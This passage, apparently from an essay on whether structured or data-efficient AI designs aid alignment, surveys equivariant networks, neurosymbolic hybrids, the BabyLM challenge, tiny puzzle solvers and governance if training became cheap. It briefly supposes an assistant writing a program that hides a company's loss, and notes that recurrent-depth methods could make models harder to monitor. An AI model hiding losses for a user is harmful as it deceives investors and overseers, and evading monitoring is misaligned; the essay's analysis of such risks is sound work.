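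Ngo and Ravanbakhsh studied one task, with models small enough to train on a single chip. Their unconstrained network was not a transformer, because ordinary transformers became unstable in training. Frontier developers have sometimes chosen unconstrained networks instead of equivariant ones. Brehmer and colleagues note that the team behind AlphaFold 3, a leading protein-structure model, found no benefit from equivariant designs and used a network without them.

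Even if the result holds at larger scales, it helps alignment less than it helps chemistry. Rotational symmetry is exact, has no exceptions and can be stated in one line, and nobody knows a comparable fact about human values. Building in the symmetry also doesn't make the network readable, since its weights are still long lists of learned numbers.

### Have general models replaced specialised ones?

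In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers covering nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series and protein structures, and found no evidence that language models can in general replace networks designed for particular kinds of data. Language models were competitive when there were only a handful of examples to learn from, or when the data came with useful text.

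Some apparent successes disappear on closer inspection. In one study, researchers removed the language model from three well-known systems for forecasting time series, and the far smaller systems that remained predicted as well or better. In another, researchers gave a model the same question about the same graph but described the graph in different ways. The choice of description changed the model's accuracy by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task.

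Rezaee also found that researchers working independently on proteins, tables and chemistry tried language-based methods and then added specialised parts back in. He concludes that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated". A language model can direct specialised computation by writing a program or calling a chemistry tool, but the program or tool still does the computation.

Rezaee selected the review's papers alone, and an independent rater agreed with his selection only moderately. Many of the papers also tested models that newer ones now outperform. Moreover, a specialised design may contain little human knowledge. TabPFN, one of the strongest systems for tables, gets most of its ability from pretraining on a huge number of artificial tasks, which fits Sutton's advice rather well.

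### Are leading systems already hybrids?

Gary Marcus is more hopeful about structured AI. He has argued since 2025 that leading models became more reliable partly by writing and running code, and that a network that hands part of a problem to a symbolic program is neurosymbolic, whatever its maker calls it. On this view, the industry has been adopting structure but attributing the resulting gains to scale.

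Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, also describes a Tufts University experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack one piece at a time. A robot system that combined a neural network for recognising objects with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural robot model. The combined system solved a four-block version it had never seen 78% of the time, while the neural models never solved it. The combined system also used almost a hundred times less energy. Marcus acknowledges that the researchers built the system for this purpose and that the neurosymbolic approach is "not a panacea".

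Chiatti and colleagues use the word just as broadly. Sutton, by contrast, told Nature, in a feature that Scientific American republished, that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". Part of this dispute is over what counts as symbolic. A Python interpreter is symbolic, but it contains no theory of the problem the model uses it to solve, so even a firm believer in scale could welcome it.

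For alignment, what a hybrid system is called matters much less than which part controls its decisions. Suppose a company asks an assistant to make its quarterly results look better. The assistant's neural network writes a program that moves a loss into the next quarter, and a symbolic interpreter runs it without arithmetic errors. Every symbolic step is correct and readable, but the decision to hide the loss came from the network. The table compares this design with other hybrids.

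| Hybrid | What the network decides | What the explicit part guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Which moves look promising | Every move is legal, and the winner is the real winner |
| AlphaProof | Which proof steps to try | No invalid proof passes |
| Language model that runs code | What to compute, and what to do with the result | The code runs as written |
| Language model behind a shield | Which action to propose | Nothing that breaks the stated rule gets through, if the shield's information is right |

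In the first two rows, the explicit part fully defines success. A code interpreter has no standard of success and will run a harmful program as readily as a useful one. Adding tools to a pretrained model can therefore make it more dangerous by letting it act on what it writes.

Chiatti and colleagues make a similar point about DeepMind's systems. A user can easily add knowledge, such as a new rule or a helpful intermediate result, but gets little explanation from the systems. AlphaProof, for example, cannot explain why it tried a particular step. They also warn that language models are often brittle when choosing tools and using the results, and that an early mistake can spread through a long task.

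So most commercially successful hybrids lack the advantages that advocates of structure hoped for. The network is trained on the same text as before, so premise 1 gains no support. These hybrids are somewhat easier to inspect, because their code and tool calls leave a record that people can check, and a record of actions is harder to fake than a written account of motives. The record helps people find out what the model did, though not always why.

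### What competition does to a safer design

A safer design makes little difference if hardly anyone uses it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development to natural selection, in which models that cost too much, or are not reliable or accurate enough, lose out to better ones. If a readable design needed ten times the computation, a developer using it would have to spend $1 billion to match a rival that spent $100 million on training. Weight-sparse transformers, the most readable language models so far, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones.

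A team may also start with a structured design and gradually weaken it. Suppose a hospital uses explicit rules to approve the treatments an AI suggests. The rules block some good suggestions, so the staff add exceptions. Later they let a network decide when an exception applies, because it is right more often than the rules. After a few years the hospital still publishes the rules, but the network makes nearly every decision. Nobody chose to give up the safeguard, and each change probably helped patients at the time.

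There is no good record of how often developers drop safeguards in this way. They have dropped other built-in structure once it stopped helping, as with symmetry in AlphaFold 3. ARIA's decision to cancel its specialised machine-learning team shows the same pressure on a programme devoted to safety.

But Sutton's examples don't show that the more accurate system wins regardless of what buyers want. Chess programmers were competing to win games and got no credit for explaining their moves. A railway that is only allowed to install signalling software with proven properties has to reject an unproven system, even if it performs better on average. Laws can require such guarantees, and insurers and buyers can favour systems that have them, but this is more likely if the safer design is a little behind than if it is ten years behind.

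### When a narrow system is enough

Many uses don't need a general system. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, argue that an AI can be extremely useful without being general. Chess programs play far better than the best human player but can do nothing else. The researchers also argue that when energy and computing power are limited, a system that uses them on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads them over many. For a pump controller or a scheduling program, a structured design may already be cheaper and more accurate as well as easier to check.

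Sutton's argument has less force when a task stays the same. A general system then has less room to outperform a narrow one, and once the narrow system is good enough, further improvement may be worth very little. For example, a hospital has no reason to replace a dosing program that is correct in every case it will be used for.

Goldfeder and colleagues, however, have the more ambitious aim of building AI that can quickly learn to exceed people at any important task. They expect to build it with self-supervised learning (in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data) and learned models of the world. Such a system would raise most of the alignment problems of a general one. Narrow systems also require someone or something to decide when to use them. If an AI agent chooses which specialised program to run, what to give it and whether to act on the answer, people still need to be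 able to trust the agent.

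## What can be learned from little data

A general-purpose AI might not need trillions of words, since children become general learners on far fewer. By age 13, a child has heard about 100 million words. BabyLM, a yearly research contest on learning from small amounts of text, contrasts this with DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion words, more than 10,000 for every word the child has heard. For the largest recent training sets, with 36 trillion tokens, the ratio is more than 200,000 to one.

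Closing this gap would make curation far easier. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about three and a half years for 100 million words and about a million years for 36 trillion tokens. But premise 4 requires that developers can make a system trained on so little data capable enough to matter.

### Is the comparison with children fair?

Counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. A child hears "cup" while holding one, whereas a network trained only on text has to work out what a cup is from the words around it. Children also start with what evolution built in. People who seem to learn a skill quickly usually have years of preparation. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after some 16 years of moving around, watching traffic and guessing what other people will do.

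Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on such preparation. They had people play a simple platform video game, in versions with and without its familiar cues disguised. In some versions, for example, recognisable objects became plain blocks. When the main cues about objects were hidden, the time people needed rose from under two minutes to more than 20. Hiding most of these cues made little difference to a reinforcement learning program, because it did not use them.

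Steven Byrnes thinks a gap between human and machine learning remains even in a fair comparison. No known general learning method could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. He also points out that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where sight or hearing matters directly. That makes it hard to attribute human intelligence to the huge amount of data that comes in through the eyes.

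The dispute matters for alignment. If children learn quickly mainly because of their prior, someone will have to supply a prior for a small-data AI, which leads back to premise 2. If the reason is that the brain has a better learning method, nobody has found that method yet or knows what values a system using it would acquire.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM began in 2023. Its main tracks limit the training text to 10 million words (Strict-Small) or 100 million (Strict). Since 2025 the organisers have also limited each model to about ten passes through its text.

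Most of the tests concern language. A model might have to assign a higher probability to "the keys are here" than to "the keys is here", or track which box holds an object after several moves. Others cover basic world knowledge and tasks that the model learns through fine-tuning. Tests of human likeness check whether people read more slowly at the words the model rates as unlikely, and whether the model learns words in roughly the order children do.

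The third challenge, in 2025, received 32 models. The most popular approach was curriculum learning, which presents text in a chosen order, usually from simple to complex. But *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best results came from new architectures and training objectives. The table compares the leading new entry on the language tests with the organisers' strongest baseline. In the first two rows, that baseline is a version of GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner.

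| Track | Leading new entry | Score | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Learning with a teacher model | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Text and images | BitMar | 49.0 | 55.8 |

Simple Diffusion and AMLM-Hard-Decay both learn by filling in hidden words, and AMLM-Hard-Decay hides the words that are currently hardest for it to predict. The prizes for human likeness in the two main tracks went to CLASS-IT, which was fine-tuned on instructions, and MoEP, which divides its work among specialised modules. Among models trained on 100 million words, no new entry matched the previous year's winner on the language tests, so progress is not steady.

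*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about curricula. Teams have ordered text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity without consistent gains. Ordering text by what the model has learned so far has worked better, and AMLM-Hard-Decay works somewhat like this. Training on speech addressed to children has not helped consistently either. These results weaken the practical case for the simple-to-complex ordering that *From Model Training to Model Raising* proposes, though that paper is mainly about values, which the contest doesn't test.

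Models can learn much of grammar from little text. On BLiMP, the main grammar test, GPT-BERT chose the grammatical sentence 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while people score close to 90%. But models trained on up to 50 million words still did little better than chance at forming questions, which children can usually do by age five.

### Can a small-data model follow instructions?

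Large language models can learn a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. The BabyLM organisers tried replacing their fine-tuning tests with prompts, but concluded that so little training data does not produce robust in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the internal mechanism for it, which detects a repeated pattern and continues it, develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A model that uses its full allowance in the 100-million-word track sees about 1.3 billion tokens, counting repetition. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the organisers still describe in-context learning from so little data as an open problem.

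This could be a serious loss for alignment. Companies now steer their models partly with written instructions, and users correct them during a conversation. If a model could not learn from its prompt, its developers would have to retrain it to make many of these corrections, so it would be harder to correct in one sense that matters for alignment.

That conclusion is tentative because the organisers tested very small networks, typically with 30 to 120 million weights, on standard language tasks and did not study safety instructions. Fine-tuning on examples of instructions might be enough for simple commands, and a future learner could develop the ability to follow instructions from less text. So far, though, the ability to take directions in ordinary language has come with large-scale pretraining, and anyone who proposes to do without that pretraining needs another way to produce the ability.

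### The 2026 entries

The fourth challenge added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. On September 8, 2026, the best score on the public leaderboard for 10 million words was 42.25, compared with 37.38 for a plain GPT-2 model. The eight best entries from other teams scored between 40.67 and 41.80. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading entry, which came from Qiushi Engine, an automated research system that reviewed the literature, devised methods and ran the experiments itself.

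These scores average nine very different measures, so 42.25 does not mean the model understands 42% of English, and the separate results are more informative. The ten entries that Yang and colleagues compare scored 67 to 73 on grammar but 36 to 41 on everyday physical common sense, where guessing gives 37.5. Ten million words seem to teach a model a good deal about grammar but almost nothing about everyday physical events, such as what happens to a wet towel on a heater.

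An entry can do very well on some tests and still rank in the middle overall. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) tested an architecture that handles relations between words separately from their content. Trained on 100 million words, one of its models had the track's highest score at the time for basic knowledge of the world. With 10 million words, the better of its two models came 6th of 127 on that test and 8th on grammar, but 53rd overall. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports a separate contest in which a different team came first in each of three categories, which were language understanding, resemblance to human processing and knowledge of Chinese characters.

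### Help from larger models

Some small-data models owe part of their success to a model that learned from far more text. Edman and Fraser's multilingual entry, described in *Qwenfant* (2026), ranked first in its track when they submitted it. Joining short fragments of training text into longer passages raised the average score from 39.5 to 45.8 without help from another model. They then took a much more complex step and had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained assistant, shorten the English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese, which raised the score to 48.5.

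The contest's rules count the words a teacher model writes, but not the trillions of tokens the teacher was trained on. A model trained on few words can therefore still depend heavily on scaled pretraining, as the textbook models did.

The teacher's judgement also affects the text. In one of Edman and Fraser's examples, a speaker says that something keeps the neighbourhoods happy, "I guess", and the shortened version omits the "I guess". It also attributes one speaker's closing remark to the other. These changes matter little for a grammar test, but a model trained on millions of such passages might learn to sound more certain than people do. Subliminal learning, the hidden transfer of traits from teacher to student, is less likely here because the student does not start from the teacher's weights.

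A teacher doesn't guarantee success either. BLM, the 2025 winner among entries with teachers, completed stories, and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. But Gul and colleagues note that none of that year's entries with teachers outperformed the entries in the 100-million-word track.

### Using the same layers repeatedly

When the amount of text is fixed, making a network larger eventually hurts, because it starts to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) explores another way to use more computing power. An ordinary transformer has separate weights for each layer, but the paper's recursive version passes text through one shared block 16 or 24 times, which adds computation without adding many weights.

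The next table compares it with the best ordinary models in the study. On the passage test, a model is right if the missing last word is among its top five guesses. The average also includes a test of knowledge about concepts.

| Training text | Model | Weights | Grammar | Last word of a passage | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | Ordinary | 29 million | 70.1 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
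| 10 million words | Recursive | 28 million | 71.0 | 13.5 | 45.8 |
| 100 million words | Ordinary | 1.22 billion | 79.7 | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| 100 million words | Recursive | 404 million | 80.7 | 50.8 | 63.9 |

Recursion helps in both cases, but by less than one point on average. Using ten times as much text, with the model sized to match, adds about 18 points. In a separate comparison on five tests, the recursive model trained on 10 million words scored 52.1, behind AMLM-Hard-Decay's 56.0. When trained on 100 million words, it beat a version of GPT-BERT by 59.9 to 58.2.

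Gülbahar and colleagues' method learns more from scarce text by using more computing power, and they say they were not trying to save any. The method is closely related to recurrent depth, the technique in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that alarmed safety researchers, so one promising way to learn from less text could make models harder to monitor.

### Tiny puzzle solvers

Two small recursive models attracted attention in 2025 for solving puzzles without pretraining on text. Guan Wang and colleagues built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then simplified the design in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about 7 million weights. On very hard sudokus, HRM solved 55% and TRM solved 87%.

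Both also tried ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, tested the models on hidden puzzles.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, developers' result | ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-2, developers' result | ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 40% | 32% | 5% | 2% |
| TRM | 45% | 40% | 8% | 6% |

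These scores were remarkable for such small networks, but ARC Prize's analysis of HRM found that its hierarchical design, which Wang and colleagues based loosely on the brain, contributed little. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly refining an answer and from training on many altered copies of each puzzle, such as rotated or recoloured ones. The model also trained on the example grids of the puzzles it was later tested on, and training on other puzzles helped only modestly.

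HRM and TRM are good evidence that a model can learn a narrow skill with little data and few weights. They are much weaker evidence about general AI, because they work on grids and cannot read a request. A model trained only on puzzles learns nothing about people that would need correcting, but its designers can specify what they want only by training it on more puzzles.

### Data efficiency at the frontier

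Investors consider a more general method plausible enough to fund, but their funding doesn't show that one will work. Flapping Airplanes, a research company that launched in January 2026 with $180 million, aims to train capable AI on far less data than current models use.

Leading developers may also be getting more out of their data. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's base models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

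Better use of data could partly explain the falling loss, but loss also falls when developers use more computing power, a larger network or more text that resembles the test. To separate these causes, someone would have to train old and new methods on the same text, as BabyLM does. Even if the new methods learn more from each token, developers can use them to get more from trillions of tokens instead of training on fewer.

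### What small-data models learn about people

None of this research on ability shows whether models trained on little text have better values. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official tests for the 2026 challenge, which cover grammar, knowledge, language understanding and resemblance to human readers and learners. None measures honesty, harmfulness or any other aspect of alignment. HRM and TRM were not tested for alignment either.

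The most relevant evidence is *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), which measured how often models assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. It compared BabyLMs with BERT, an older Google model trained on about 3 billion tokens, and found that BabyLMs picked up stereotypes in much the same way. Models with better language skills tended to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine BabyLMs and 0.75 across 16 standard models.

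A small data set is easier to clean than a large one, but it still needs cleaning. An automatic classifier marked 3.12% of the sentences in the BabyLM contest's text as toxic, compared with 0.95% in a close copy of BERT's training text. Gul and colleagues mention that some BabyLMs had produced hate speech in conversations with a teacher model, and the contest's organisers released a cleaned version of the text for 2026.

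When Trhlik and colleagues trained a model from scratch, it picked up bias early, while its language skills improved more slowly. Stopping sooner or using less text might therefore weaken those skills before it removed much bias. The team clearly reduced bias by instead adding a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the training set 59% larger. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicates reduced bias only slightly.

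This counts against premise 1 in its literal form, because the content of the text mattered more than the amount. The comparison with BERT doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text, since the two kinds of model also differ in design and content. Stereotypes are also only a small part of alignment.

### If capable AI became cheap

Success could make AI harder to govern. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that training a human-level, brain-like AI from scratch will take only about one gaming graphics card. He expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build superintelligence. Knowing where every large data centre is and what runs in it would then help a government only slightly.

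In his experience, researchers trying to replace language models with something more powerful often describe their work as more controllable, robust or interpretable. He thinks most of them sincerely believe this but are mistaken, and that public campaigns against language models can end up helping these researchers.

A system that learns from little data may still need a lot of computing power. Byrnes bases his estimate mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and others think a network that learned as efficiently as a person would have to be enormous, perhaps with 100 trillion weights. Gülbahar and colleagues' recursive models also use extra computing power to make up for scarce text. If the same holds for more capable systems, their developers will still need large data centres, which regulators can inspect. A single graphics card can train a competitive BabyLM on 10 million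 words in minutes, but such models are far too weak to be dangerous.

Training that needs less compute also helps safety researchers. Trhlik and colleagues cut an experiment on bias from more than 500 GPU hours to just over 30 by using a BabyLM instead of BERT. University groups could test many more ideas about training text with experiments that small.

But a large number of builders could cancel out a large gain in safety. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5% chance of producing a dangerously misaligned system. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If a new method cuts the risk to 0.1% per builder but lets 10,000 groups build such systems, the probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. In practice the groups would copy each other's designs, so their failures would not be independent, and a safe design could spread as easily as a dangerous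 one. Developers would still have to find the safe design before the new method became widely known.
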